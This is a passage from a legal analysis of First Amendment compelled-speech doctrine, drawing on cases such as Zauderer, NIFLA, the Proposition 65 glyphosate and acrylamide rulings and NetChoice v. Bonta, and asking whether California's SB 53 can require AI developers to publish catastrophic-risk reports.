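The city's expert said that larger warnings work better, and some tobacco and prescription drug warnings take up at least 20 percent of a label or advertisement. But the expert relied on a study of a very similar warning that covered only 10 percent of the image, and concluded from it that the warning improved people's understanding of the health risks and might lead them to buy fewer sugary drinks. The city's evidence thus suggested that a warning half the size would achieve its aims.

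The Ninth Circuit took part of its reasoning from a 2018 Supreme Court case about notices for unlicensed pregnancy centres. California had required those notices to appear in as many as 13 languages, in larger or contrasting type, and the Court thought they would drown out the centres' own messages. San Francisco had not shown that its bordered box would avoid the same effect. The Ninth Circuit said it was not deciding that every 10 percent warning is valid or that every larger one is invalid.

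This is somewhat hard to reconcile with *Zauderer*, where the Court refused to strike down disclosure rules just because someone could imagine another way to achieve the same goal. Ikuta objected that her colleagues seemed to be asking whether a smaller warning would be enough. Perhaps this case differs because the expert's own study had tested a smaller warning. Either way, a city or state that wants a prominent warning should collect evidence about its size before passing the law.

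SB 53 looks fairly safe on this point. A transparency report on a company's website takes no space away from its advertising, and the company can write whatever it likes elsewhere on the site. The objection would be stronger against a law that required a permanent warning in a chatbot's window. A disclosure's length can also be a burden. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a disclaimer too detailed to fit on an accountant's business card, which in practice stopped accountants from calling themselves specialists on their cards. AI companies that already publish long system cards would need to show that a required report costs much more, or that it discourages them from saying something else.

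### Does the state have to be correcting a deception?

In *Zauderer* the Court said that a disclosure rule is valid if it is reasonably related to "preventing deception of consumers." It mentioned no other aim. If the test covers only that aim, a state can't use it to defend most AI disclosure laws, because duties like those in SB 53 apply whether or not a company has misled anybody.

The Supreme Court applied the Zauderer test again in 2010, in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz, P. A. v. United States*. Federal law required firms advertising help with debt to identify themselves as debt relief agencies and to say that they help people file for bankruptcy. The Milavetz law firm objected that nobody had shown its advertisements to be misleading. The Court thought it obvious that advertisements promising debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy could mislead people, and Congress had also heard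 evidence of such advertising. The Court upheld the requirement as applied to the firm.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this ruling. The Court said that one of the essential features the law shared with Ohio's rule was that it corrected misleading advertisements. But preventing deception was the only interest the government put forward, so the justices did not need to consider any other.

The origin labels in *American Meat Institute* corrected no misleading claim, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether *Zauderer* applies to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. The court upheld the labels 9–2. Judge Williams, writing for the majority, admitted that *Zauderer* could be read either way. He relied on the Supreme Court's reasoning that sellers have only a minimal interest in withholding facts, which would apply equally when the state has some other reason to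 inform consumers. The majority overruled the court's earlier decisions to the extent that they had limited the test to preventing deception.

Two of the judges who upheld the labels wrote separately and disagreed about how strict the test is. The majority had suggested that the *Zauderer* test could be seen largely as a version of *Central Hudson* for cases where the state has already met several of the requirements. Judge Rogers thought this blurred two different tests, and that laws requiring facts deserve lighter review because they threaten free speech less than bans do. In Judge Kavanaugh's view there was only one test, and *Zauderer* set out the conditions, which he called stringent, that *Central Hudson* imposes when the state compels a disclosure. Under his version, a state could require facts for reasons other than preventing deception, but it would have to prove a substantial interest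 and meet every condition.

Judge Brown's dissent contains the fullest argument for limiting the test. A state may ban a deceptive advertisement outright, she reasoned, so it may also take the milder step of making the advertiser add the missing facts. Without the deception, the state has no power to ban the advertisement and therefore no milder step to take. She also pointed out that *Zauderer* concerned advertisers, who had already chosen to speak, and thought it gave the state no licence to make a silent business start speaking. (Judge Henderson joined this dissent, and wrote another objecting that the original three-judge panel had ignored the court's own precedent.)

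Brown's argument would be a serious problem for SB 53, which requires a report even from a company that has said nothing about catastrophe. The argument explains the result in *Zauderer* well, but it makes the Court's reasoning about consumers almost unnecessary. If only Ohio's power to ban the advertisement mattered, the Court had little need to explain why a seller's interest in hiding facts is minimal. Brown's reading would also make many familiar label requirements harder to defend. The majority mentioned ingredient lists, fibre content and washing instructions, none of which depends on the seller having said something misleading first.

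In *American Beverage* the Ninth Circuit agreed with the D.C. Circuit and applied the test to a health warning. Judge Nguyen disagreed and warned that her colleagues were inviting reversal by the Supreme Court. She would have applied *Central Hudson* to any commercial speech that is not false or misleading. An advertisement is not misleading merely because it is incomplete, and the Supreme Court presumes that some accurate information is better than none. She noted that another Ninth Circuit judge had suggested the same limit in an earlier case.

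In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold still described the deception-only reading as a minority position, but it has some influence even on judges who don't adopt it. In xAI's challenge to California's training data law, Judge Bernal chose the *Central Hudson* test partly because the Supreme Court had so rarely applied the Zauderer test outside misleading advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, urged the Ninth Circuit in July to apply the Zauderer test on appeal and compared the law to an ingredient label.

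The Supreme Court could settle the matter, and two judges from the meat case are now justices. Ketanji Brown Jackson was the trial judge who refused to block the labels, according to a brief by Food & Water Watch (2014), an advocacy group that supported them. Kavanaugh's concurrence is more informative, because he accepted a government interest unrelated to preventing deception. Justice Thomas is the clearest sceptic. In *Milavetz* he doubted that compelling commercial speech is any less serious than suppressing it, citing *Riley*, the charity fundraising case, and offered to reconsider *Zauderer* altogether.

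A deception-only ruling would hurt the states, but they could still require some factual disclosures. They would have to defend their laws under *Central Hudson*, with better evidence and closer tailoring. They could also argue that a disclosure corrects a company's own misleading claims. If a developer advertises its model as safe and leaves out a failed safety test, the advertisement looks much like Zauderer's promise that losing clients would owe no fees. That argument would work only against developers that make such claims, and would justify requiring only the facts needed to correct them.

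### Should the law protect listeners or speakers?

The argument over deception reflects a disagreement about why the First Amendment protects commercial speech. Robert Post, a Yale law professor, is the best-known defender of the view that it does so for the sake of listeners, and he applies that view to disclosure laws in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015). Post argues that the Constitution protects speakers in public debate because citizens must be free to take part in forming public opinion, but that in commerce it mainly protects the flow of information to the audience. On his account, courts should be far more suspicious of bans on commercial speech than of requirements to state facts, because bans reduce that flow and required facts add to it.

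In the meat case, Rogers cited Post's earlier work and quoted a Second Circuit ruling on labels for products containing mercury, in which the court reasoned that accurate disclosure helps people discover the truth. If this view is right, Brown's distinction between correcting an advertisement and requiring a new statement matters very little, because the consumer learns something useful either way.

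One objection is that the theory seems to set no limit on what the state may demand, since people can always use more information. Kavanaugh raised this worry about curious customers. Defenders can reply that the rest of the test sets limits, because the fact must concern the product, serve a real interest, and not crowd out the seller's own speech. That reply works fairly well for food labels but less well for AI, where almost anything about a model could bear on safety and the state could keep adding required disclosures.

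Other judges and advocates start from the speaker's interests. Brown argued that adults are free moral agents and that the government needs a good reason to coerce them, even when they are selling something. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that promotes free enterprise, complains that *Zauderer* lets the government take a share of private advertising to promote its own priorities. The complaint has some force against San Francisco's bordered box, which took up a fifth of the advertisement.

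The usual defense of such requirements is that a lawyer who must mention court costs is not being made to profess a belief. The lawyer can also add any explanation that seems useful, as the Court noted about the law firm in *Milavetz*. This defense seems right for a fact such as a test score, because a company that must publish the score can still argue alongside it that the test was badly designed.

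The reply is much weaker when the state demands a risk judgment, which is closer to the compelled opinions that the Court distinguished in *Zauderer*. Post also treats required opinions separately from required facts, so his theory does not automatically extend from facts to opinions.

Listeners' interest in being informed is one argument for compelling a company to estimate the risk. The developer knows more about its model than any outsider, and its honest view could be very informative. But readers couldn't check the estimate, and a company worried about penalties would probably have its lawyers make it as vague as possible, so the public might learn less from it than from the test results.

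Some critics worry more about how officials could use the power to demand disclosures than about the company's conscience. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has made this argument about laws that require internet companies to explain how they moderate content. To enforce such a law, officials have to investigate whether the explanation is accurate, and they can use the investigation to punish editorial decisions they dislike. A company that expects this may change its decisions in advance.

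How serious this danger is for AI companies depends on what officials may check. If a law requires a test score, an investigator can check whether the company ran the test and reported the result correctly, which leaves little room for political pressure. SB 53 gives the attorney general more room, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk excuses an honest mistake only if it was reasonable. An attorney general who thought a company was understating or exaggerating the risk could argue that its assessment was unreasonable.

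## When is a required statement about risk too controversial?

In *Zauderer*, the U.S. Supreme Court described Ohio's disclosure about legal costs as "purely factual and uncontroversial," but it did not clearly make those words a condition of lenient review. It did make them a condition in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), so a state that requires a controversial statement can no longer rely on the *Zauderer* test, even if the statement is true.

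Courts still disagree about what "controversial" means. On a narrow reading, a statement is controversial when it makes the speaker take a side in a political fight, while on a broader reading, a serious scientific dispute about it is enough. The broader reading is a much bigger obstacle for laws about AI risk, because experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

### Two notices for pregnancy centres

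*NIFLA* concerned crisis pregnancy centres, which offer free pregnancy-related services and try to persuade women not to have abortions. A 2015 California law required one notice from licensed clinics and another from centres without a medical licence.

California required licensed clinics to tell their clients that the state ran programmes offering free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion to women who qualified, and to give them a county phone number. A clinic that existed to talk women out of abortion would have had to tell them how to get one at public expense. The notice was accurate, but Justice Thomas, writing for a majority of five, held that the Zauderer test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and one of those services was abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

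The Court did not decide which stricter test applied, because it thought the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California wanted low-income women to know about its programmes, but the law left out most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which together served more than 5.6 million patients a year. It also left out clinics that could have enrolled women in the programmes immediately. The state could have spread the information itself, through advertising or signs on public land near the centres. California replied that it had already tried advertising and many eligible women still had not enrolled. It had no evidence for this, and Thomas suggested that some women might not want the services.

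Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no state medical licence and no licensed medical provider supervising their services. The Court did not object to this notice as controversial. It ruled that even if the Zauderer test applied, the notice failed because California had not shown that anyone needed the information. The state's own lawyer denied at oral argument that the law rested on women failing to realise what the centres were. The law was also selective, covering centres that offered pregnancy tests but not those that offered non-prescription contraceptives. And because the notice had to appear in every advertisement, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry 29 extra words from the government.

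The ruling on unlicensed centres matters for AI laws as much as the one on abortion, because it means a state must show that a required disclosure addresses a real problem, even when the disclosure is purely factual. California's legislature found that AI developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent, which helps the state defend SB 53, though a judge could ask for the evidence behind that finding. In *NIFLA* the Court left California free to present better evidence about the unlicensed centres.

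Four of the five justices in the majority signed a short concurrence by Justice Kennedy, who saw a real possibility that California had targeted the centres for their beliefs. The majority opinion did not decide that question. This makes *NIFLA* harder to apply to other laws, because it is difficult to know how much the suspicion of bias influenced the majority's reasoning.

### No special rule for professionals

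The Ninth Circuit had upheld the notice for licensed clinics by treating it as "professional speech," a category that several appeals courts recognised. The category covered people who provide personal services under a state licence, such as doctors and lawyers. States could regulate what these people said at work under a more lenient test. One court had applied the category to fortune tellers.

In NIFLA v. Becerra, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category with less First Amendment protection. Justice Thomas reasoned that professionals often disagree in good faith, and that the public loses when the government decides which of them is right. He quoted an account of governments using doctors for political ends, including Soviet officials who ordered doctors to refuse medical leave to workers on a railway project. He also worried that a state could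 reduce anyone's free speech rights just by requiring a licence.

States can still require professionals to make factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and they can regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech. The second power lets a state require doctors to explain the risks of an operation before the patient consents. It didn't cover California's notice, because clinics had to give the notice to every client, even those not considering a medical procedure.

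A state could not expect courts to apply a lighter test to an AI law just because it licensed frontier developers and called their safety reports professional speech. But the Court left open whether there is a persuasive reason to treat professional speech differently.

### Breyer's warning about ordinary disclosure laws

Near the end of his discussion of the licensed clinics in *NIFLA*, Thomas wrote that the Court was not casting doubt on health and safety warnings of a kind "long considered permissible." He said the same of laws that make sellers state plain, undisputed facts about their products.

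AI laws are too new to get much help from what Thomas wrote about long-accepted warnings. A state would have to rely on what he wrote about product facts, and so would have to argue again about what counts as uncontroversial.

Justice Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the assurance would cause more lawsuits than it prevented. He objected that Thomas had not explained how to tell a protected warning from a suspect one, or why a law that California had justified partly on health grounds fell outside the passage. Breyer also pointed out that nearly every disclosure law makes someone deliver a particular message, so treating such laws as presumptively unconstitutional could endanger much ordinary regulation. For example, California hospitals must tell parents about child seat belts, and New York City requires signs by lifts showing where the stairs are. Neither message describes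 the speaker's own product, so it was unclear whether either would still qualify for lenient review.

Breyer also objected that the majority had treated the notice as controversial because its topic was. Abortion is controversial, he argued, but the existence of a state programme is not "a fact of debatable truth," and the notice expressed no preference between abortion and childbirth. In 1992 the Court had let Pennsylvania require doctors to tell women seeking abortions about help with adoption and childbirth. Breyer saw no fair reason to allow that requirement but forbid one to tell pregnant women about abortion services.

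Breyer's distinction is sensible, and the law has become harder to follow because the majority didn't adopt it. If a true statement can be controversial because of its topic, courts need a way to decide which topics count, and Thomas didn't provide one.

### Phone radiation and the political reading

The narrow reading of *NIFLA* comes from the Ninth Circuit's *CTIA* (2019), in which a wireless industry trade association challenged an ordinance in Berkeley, California. The city required phone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency radiation. The notice stated that phones must meet federal exposure guidelines "to assure safety," that customers might exceed those guidelines by carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra, and that the phone's instructions explained how to use it safely.

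The appeals court first ruled for Berkeley in 2017. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the judges to reconsider it in light of *NIFLA*, and they ruled for Berkeley again, 2–1. Judge Fletcher rejected the idea that a factual statement becomes controversial whenever someone can connect it to a controversial issue. In his view, the clinics' notice had failed because it favored one side in a political fight and contradicted the clinics' whole purpose. He wrote, in a passage that Courthouse News reported, that phone shops faced nothing comparable.

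CTIA objected that nobody had proved phone radiation dangerous. Fletcher agreed that the evidence before the court didn't prove danger, but he considered this irrelevant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phones, had set its exposure limits knowing that no danger had been proved, and it already required manufacturers to put information about exposure in their manuals. The manual for the iPhone 3G, for example, warned that exposure might exceed the guidelines if the phone was less than 15 millimetres from the body. Berkeley thought customers didn't read the manuals and wanted to make sure they saw the warning.

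Fletcher then checked the notice sentence by sentence and found each one literally true. He acknowledged that a true statement can still mislead, but he found this notice largely reassuring because it told buyers that their phones had to meet a federal standard.

Judge Friedland dissented both times. In 2017, according to Courthouse News, she complained that her colleagues had read the notice's sentences one by one and missed the overall message that carrying a phone in a pocket is not safe. Friedland seems to have had the better argument about how customers would read the notice. They would be unlikely to guess from it that the FCC had set its limits about 50 times below the level at which heating from the radiation harmed laboratory animals, or that the agency had said exceeding those limits did not necessarily make a phone unsafe.

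Berkeley dropped a sentence about greater risk to children from the ordinance because a judge held that federal law preempted it. In 2020 a district court granted CTIA judgment against the rest of the ordinance, again because of federal preemption. That ruling did not depend on free speech, so it left Fletcher's reading of *NIFLA* in place.

### Acrylamide and the scientific reading

The broader reading developed in cases about Proposition 65, a law California voters adopted in 1986. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any chemical "known to the state to cause cancer." Businesses face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law.

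Acrylamide forms when people fry, roast or bake certain foods. California added it to its Proposition 65 list in 1990, twelve years before anyone detected it in food, because it had caused cancer in rats and mice. The California Chamber of Commerce sued to stop new lawsuits over acrylamide warnings on food. The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in its favour in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022).

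The judges found that "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources" made the acrylamide warning controversial, though nobody suggested that acrylamide was a political issue like abortion. They declined to define "controversial" and said in a footnote that the scientific debate would satisfy any definition. That was surely too hasty, since Judge Fletcher had read *NIFLA* three years earlier as a case about political controversy, and a scientific debate might not satisfy that definition.

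The word "known" also made the warning misleading. Under Proposition 65, a chemical can be "known" to cause cancer even if the evidence comes only from animals, and California conceded that it did not know whether acrylamide causes cancer in humans. Shoppers would not guess this, and consumers in a survey took the warning to mean that eating the food would increase their own risk of cancer. However, the rodents had developed tumours only at about 500 times the average American's daily intake.

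Food companies could do little to correct that impression. The trial judge found that Proposition 65 did not let businesses add information to the warning at their discretion, whereas Berkeley's phone shops could add their own comments to the required notice. A company that wrote its own warning risked a lawsuit, and it could avoid the duty to warn only by proving that its product posed no significant risk. Smaller companies often chose to print a warning they thought was unfounded. Between 2015 and October 2020, private enforcers gave notice of almost 1,000 alleged acrylamide violations.

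California then rewrote the warning to call acrylamide a "probable" carcinogen instead of a "known" one. According to the National Law Review, the state argued that the new wording ended the case, while the Chamber replied that conflicting evidence still made the warning misleading. The district court ruled on 2 May 2025. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Trial Court Strikes Down California's Prop 65 Acrylamide Warning Requirements* reports that the judge held the requirement unconstitutional for acrylamide in food, even with the more cautious wording.

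### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the main active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto and a group of farming associations, including the National Association of Wheat Growers (NAWG), challenged the Proposition 65 warning for glyphosate in the Ninth Circuit case *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023). The scientific debate was more lopsided than the one about acrylamide, with nearly all the regulators disagreeing with the warning.

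California had listed glyphosate because of a decision by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which works with the World Health Organization. In March 2015, an IARC panel of 17 scientists classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, citing limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. California law then required the state's health agency to add glyphosate to the list, although the agency had twice concluded that glyphosate in drinking water was unlikely to be a cancer hazard.

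The table compares the conclusions the judges had before them in the two disputes. A dash means the court's opinion reports no conclusion from that body.

| Body | Acrylamide | Glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |
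| US National Toxicology Program | Reasonably expected to be a human carcinogen | – |
| US National Cancer Institute | No consistent evidence that acrylamide in food is associated with cancer | – |
| American Cancer Society | In food, unlikely to affect the risk of most common cancers | – |
| California's health hazard agency | Listed because of studies in rats and mice | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard in drinking water |
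| Regulators in the EU, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea | – | Unlikely to be carcinogenic to humans |

The bodies disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. In this field, a hazard is something that can cause cancer at some level of exposure, even an unrealistic one. A risk is the likelihood that it will cause cancer at the exposures people experience. IARC assesses only hazards. No agency had found that glyphosate posed a cancer *risk*, and the Ninth Circuit observed that Proposition 65 exists to tell consumers about risks.

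California tried several wordings for its cancer warning. In the standard version, the state called glyphosate "known" to cause cancer. In later drafts, it explained that it had listed glyphosate because of IARC and that the EPA disagreed. In September 2022, with the appeal already under way, it adopted a version without the word "known." Readers would learn that IARC considered glyphosate probably carcinogenic, that the EPA considered it unlikely to be, that other authorities had "made similar determinations," and that many factors affected their "potential risk."

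The court rejected every version by two votes to one. Judge Callahan accepted that each sentence of the 2022 warning might be true but thought its overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe. In her view, the state made the science look evenly balanced by mentioning IARC and the EPA one after the other, and the vague reference to other authorities did not show how isolated IARC was. She thought the word "risk" was misleading too, because readers would assume that someone had found a risk. Callahan in effect adopted Friedland's way of reading a notice, although she cited Fletcher's opinion for the rule that a literally true statement can mislead.

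Callahan also called the warning controversial because the sellers fundamentally disagreed with it. Their disagreement counted because most authorities supported their position at the time. She said in a footnote that harm to their business was not enough. Disagreement alone would be an alarming test, since any company could use it to defeat a disclosure.

California also lost under intermediate scrutiny. Callahan did not think that warning people about an unconfirmed risk directly advanced public health, and the state could instead publish its view on its own website or buy advertisements. The decision upheld a permanent injunction, so it was a ruling on the merits rather than a prediction about who would win.

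### What if companies create the controversy?

Judge Schroeder dissented in the glyphosate case and wanted the trial judge to look at the 2022 warning first. She considered *NIFLA* a poor guide to consumer protection, because it concerned abortion. A warning about a product's dangers always conflicts with the manufacturer's aim of selling more of it, so a conflict with the speaker's mission could not be a useful sign of controversy. She also thought her colleagues trusted the EPA too readily. In 2022 a different Ninth Circuit panel had set aside the agency's finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, because substantial evidence did not support it. (The EPA stood by its view and promised a better explanation.)

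Her most troubling objection was that manufacturers can create a controversy. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, and a rule that excuses sellers from disputed warnings rewards that strategy. The majority replied that this worry might have some validity, but that nobody had manufactured the debate over glyphosate. That may well be true, but it gives judges no way to recognise a manufactured debate. The danger is obvious for AI, where the companies that would have to publish the warnings also employ many of the leading experts.

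But Friedland had cautioned in the phone case that people stop believing warnings if they see too many about trivial risks. That is a good reason to want solid evidence, though it supports a demanding standard of proof better than a rule that the state loses whenever there is a serious dispute.

Callahan took a firmer position. She accepted that waiting for certainty can be dangerous, but wrote that evolving science was "all the more reason to provide robust First Amendment protections." As a result, a legislature has the least power to require a warning about a technology when the danger is new, which may be when a warning would be most useful.

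The Ninth Circuit has left open the possibility that a strong enough reason could justify compelling an accurate but controversial statement. In both the acrylamide and glyphosate cases, it noted that no court seemed to have held that the government can never do so. Preventing mass casualties is about as strong a reason as a state could offer. But California would still have to satisfy a stricter test than *Zauderer* and explain why it would not work for the state to publish the warning itself.

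### Cigarettes

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted a much more aggressive warning in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ordered tobacco companies to cover the top half of the front and back of each cigarette pack with a written health warning and a realistic colour picture. One picture showed a woman with a large tumour on her neck. The companies argued that such pictures were not factual because they appealed to people's emotions.

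The judges reasoned that a picture can upset people and still show accurately what a disease looks like, so they applied the *Zauderer* test. They treated a statement as controversial if its truth is unsettled or if its subject is a live political dispute, combining the two readings of *NIFLA*. The link between smoking and disease is clearly neither unsettled nor a live political dispute. The court decided only the free speech claim and sent the companies' other objections back to the trial judge.

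Cigarette warnings are a useful comparison with glyphosate because they contradict the seller's message about as strongly as any warning could, yet the companies' opposition did not make them controversial. A state can therefore require an unwelcome and even frightening statement about a product if the evidence is good enough. But the cigarette warnings were supported by decades of research and an overwhelming consensus, and it would be hard to name a claim about catastrophic AI risk with comparable support.

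### What a true statement about AI might imply

A legislature could easily write an accurate sentence about AI that misleads people. Suppose a law required developers to publish the statement "Independent experts have not established that this model is safe." That might be true of every frontier model, but a customer would probably read it as a warning about this one. Berkeley's phone buyers might similarly have concluded that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous.

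Test scores can mislead too. Some readers will take a high score on virology problems to mean that the model can help someone build a weapon, while specialists may think the problems are too easy to show that. Under SB 53, the developer can at least explain the result in the same report.

The difference between hazard and risk also applies to AI test results. A finding that a model completed a simulated cyberattack resembles a finding of hazard, because it shows what the model can do under some conditions. The likelihood that someone will use the model in a real attack depends on its safeguards, who has access to it, and whether attackers already have better tools. If a law requires a company to disclose the test result but labels it a "risk," the company could object on the same grounds as Callahan did to the glyphosate warning.

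### Is AI catastrophe more disputed than glyphosate?

By the time of the glyphosate ruling, people had used the chemical for almost fifty years, and it was among the most studied in the world. Scientists disagreed about how to interpret a large body of evidence. Disagreement about AI catastrophe goes deeper, because researchers have no long record of such events to calculate a rate from, and they argue about what would count as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun has publicly dismissed such fears.

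A court that followed the acrylamide and glyphosate rulings would very probably treat the statement that frontier AI poses a catastrophic risk as controversial. California would have one advantage it lacked in the glyphosate case, since regulators around the world have not broadly agreed that frontier models are safe. That might not help much, because the state lost the acrylamide case even though IARC and two federal bodies supported its concern.

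The state would have a better chance under Fletcher's political reading, but it could still lose. A judge would have to decide whether a statement about catastrophe takes a side in a heated political dispute or merely concerns a subject that politicians argue about. President Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws has made AI regulation more openly political, so a company could argue that the state is making it campaign for regulation.

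AI companies disagree about the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies would have trouble claiming that a required sentence about catastrophic risk contradicts their core beliefs. A developer that regards warnings of catastrophe as hype could make that claim sincerely. If a court gave weight to the speaker's beliefs, as the Ninth Circuit has, the same sentence might be controversial for one company and not for another. That would complicate a facial challenge, unless the challengers relied on the scientific dispute alone.

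None of this applies neatly to SB 53, because the state does not write the company's conclusion or make it repeat an outside body's opinion, like IARC's. A developer that considers the risk negligible can publish that view and explain its reasons.

The one federal ruling on a California AI disclosure law also gives the states some encouragement. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that in March 2026 Judge Bernal suggested he might regard the state's required summaries of training data as factual and uncontroversial. But those summaries cover what goes into a model, which is much less disputed than what the model might do.

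A sceptical developer could still object to having to describe its assessments in terms of "catastrophic risk," as California defines it. The developer can say that its model is safe, but readers may assume that a company which publishes such an assessment has something to worry about. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They also see an informal pattern in the recent cases, in which judges are warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that simply explain how it works. SB 53's risk summaries fall somewhere between the two.

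## Why did the Ninth Circuit block California's reports on content moderation and on harm to children?

SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk but leaves the conclusions to them. Two earlier California internet laws took the same approach. The Age-Appropriate Design Code required online businesses to assess whether their products could harm children, and AB 587 required social networks to report how they dealt with hate speech and similar material. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless blocked both reporting requirements in 2024, in opinions 19 days apart.

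The same three judges heard both appeals on one day that July, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions. Lawyers disagree about how broadly they apply. On a narrow reading, the rulings protect companies only from having to tell the state what they think about other people's speech, while a broad reading extends that protection to almost any opinion the state might demand. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk would probably be protected only under the broad reading.

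### Eight questions about children

California's Design Code, enacted in 2022, covered businesses whose online services children under 18 were likely to use. Its main duty was to write a report, called a Data Protection Impact Assessment, before offering a new product. The business had to identify any risk of "material detriment" to children from the way it managed data, then make a timed plan to reduce or remove each risk before children got access. The attorney general could demand copies of the reports and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation of the act and $7,500 per child for an intentional one.

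NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect, and a trial judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 Judge Smith, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), upheld that order only for the impact assessment and the provisions that made no sense without it. The table lists the eight questions in the assessment and how the court classified them.

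| What the business had to consider | The court's treatment |
|---|---|
| Whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content | About content |
| Whether it could lead harmful contacts to target children | About content |
| Whether it could let children witness or take part in harmful conduct | About content |
| Whether it could let a harmful contact exploit children | About content |
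| Whether the product's algorithms could harm children | Not classified |
| Whether its targeted advertising could harm children | About content |
| Whether and how it uses design features to extend use of the product | Left undecided |
| Whether, how and why it collects or processes children's sensitive personal information | Left undecided |

The judges blocked the whole assessment because most of the questions were about content. The question about algorithms is the closest to one about AI safety, and Smith did not put it in either group.

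### Why a business had to "opine"

California argued that the assessment did not make anyone express a message. It said the act regulated data and the assessment encouraged businesses to look for problems early. A business that substantially complied with the assessment rules got 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue. Smith replied that the assessment's main effect was still to make businesses speak. He added that a state can't protect a speech requirement from challenge by putting it in the same statute as rules about conduct.

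At the hearing, the state made a better argument. It suggested that a company could measure how likely children were to see harmful material without expressing any view about what was harmful. Smith tested this with the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then gets more content about them because the site has profiled the student's interests. Some of that content might encourage starvation, and some might help a sick child find treatment. The company has to decide which content is harmful before it can say whether the profiling creates a risk.

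That answer is persuasive for the questions about content, but it would be less persuasive against SB 53, because California has already defined the harm there, largely in deaths, serious injuries and dollars. A developer still has to judge how likely its model is to contribute to killing more than 50 people, but this is a different kind of judgment from the one in Smith's example, because the developer doesn't have to decide whether those deaths would be bad.

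The court's second objection was that the law turned businesses into censors. A company that found a risk of harmful content had to plan how to reduce that risk, and the obvious way was to remove or hide the content. California replied that the mitigation duty did not mention content and applied only to data practices. But the act defined the relevant risks through the eight questions, so Smith thought the duty covered content too. He compared it to a 1960s Dallas rule that made cinemas tell the city whether their films were suitable for children.

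A law that only required a company to publish an assessment would avoid this second objection. It would still have to answer the first.

### Why confidentiality did not help

The assessments stayed confidential and privileged after a business gave them to the attorney general, and California argued that this put them outside the First Amendment. Judge Smith wrote that the state had cited no authority for that, and pointed to a 2021 Supreme Court ruling on a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. That case was mostly about freedom of association rather than compelled opinions, but it shows that the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only audience.

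Confidentiality came up again when the court asked whether the law was narrowly tailored. Smith accepted that keeping the reports private reduced the burden on businesses, but he observed that a secret report does little to inform the public about how companies use children's data. So confidentiality helped California on one part of the test but may have hurt it on another, at least to the extent that the state wanted to inform the public.

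### Why strict scrutiny applied, and why the assessment failed it

The trial judge had found it hard to tell whether the act regulated only commercial speech, so she assumed that it did and blocked it under intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court could have done the same, but Smith wrote that strict scrutiny plainly applied to the assessment, which made the ruling much more useful to other companies.

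Smith found none of the three *Bolger* factors. The reports were not advertisements, and businesses had no clear economic motive for writing them. The third factor is whether the speech refers to a product, and Smith said the reports went beyond a company's own services to "highly controversial issues of public concern." This is the least convincing part of the analysis, because a report on whether a particular app could harm children is surely about that app, even if it is also about something else.

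Smith gave two reasons for applying strict scrutiny: the law compelled speech "with a particular message about controversial issues," and it made private companies censor speech because of its content. The first reason seems overstated, because California chose the subject of the reports but left a business free to conclude that its product posed no risk.

The judges assumed for the sake of argument that protecting children from unwanted material, such as videos promoting self-harm, was a compelling interest. But they thought the state could pursue it less restrictively by encouraging companies to offer content filters, teaching parents and children to use them, or enforcing existing criminal laws. The assessment also covered much material that does not harm children or that helps them. Smith cited examples from the American Civil Liberties Union, including mental health resources, news about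 school shootings and climate change, and teenagers' own posts about a breakup or a college rejection.

California also said the assessments would make companies think about their products in advance. Smith answered that most of the questions were about content, and that the rest were too general to help a business identify its harmful practices. The state could have written disclosure rules about data practices and product design without mentioning harmful content.

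These alternatives do more to limit what children see than to make companies examine their own products, which the state also wanted. A content filter, for example, doesn't tell anyone how an app uses a child's location. A state defending an AI law would argue that its case is even stronger than California's, because outsiders often can't learn what a developer's internal tests found unless the developer tells them.

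### The limits the court set

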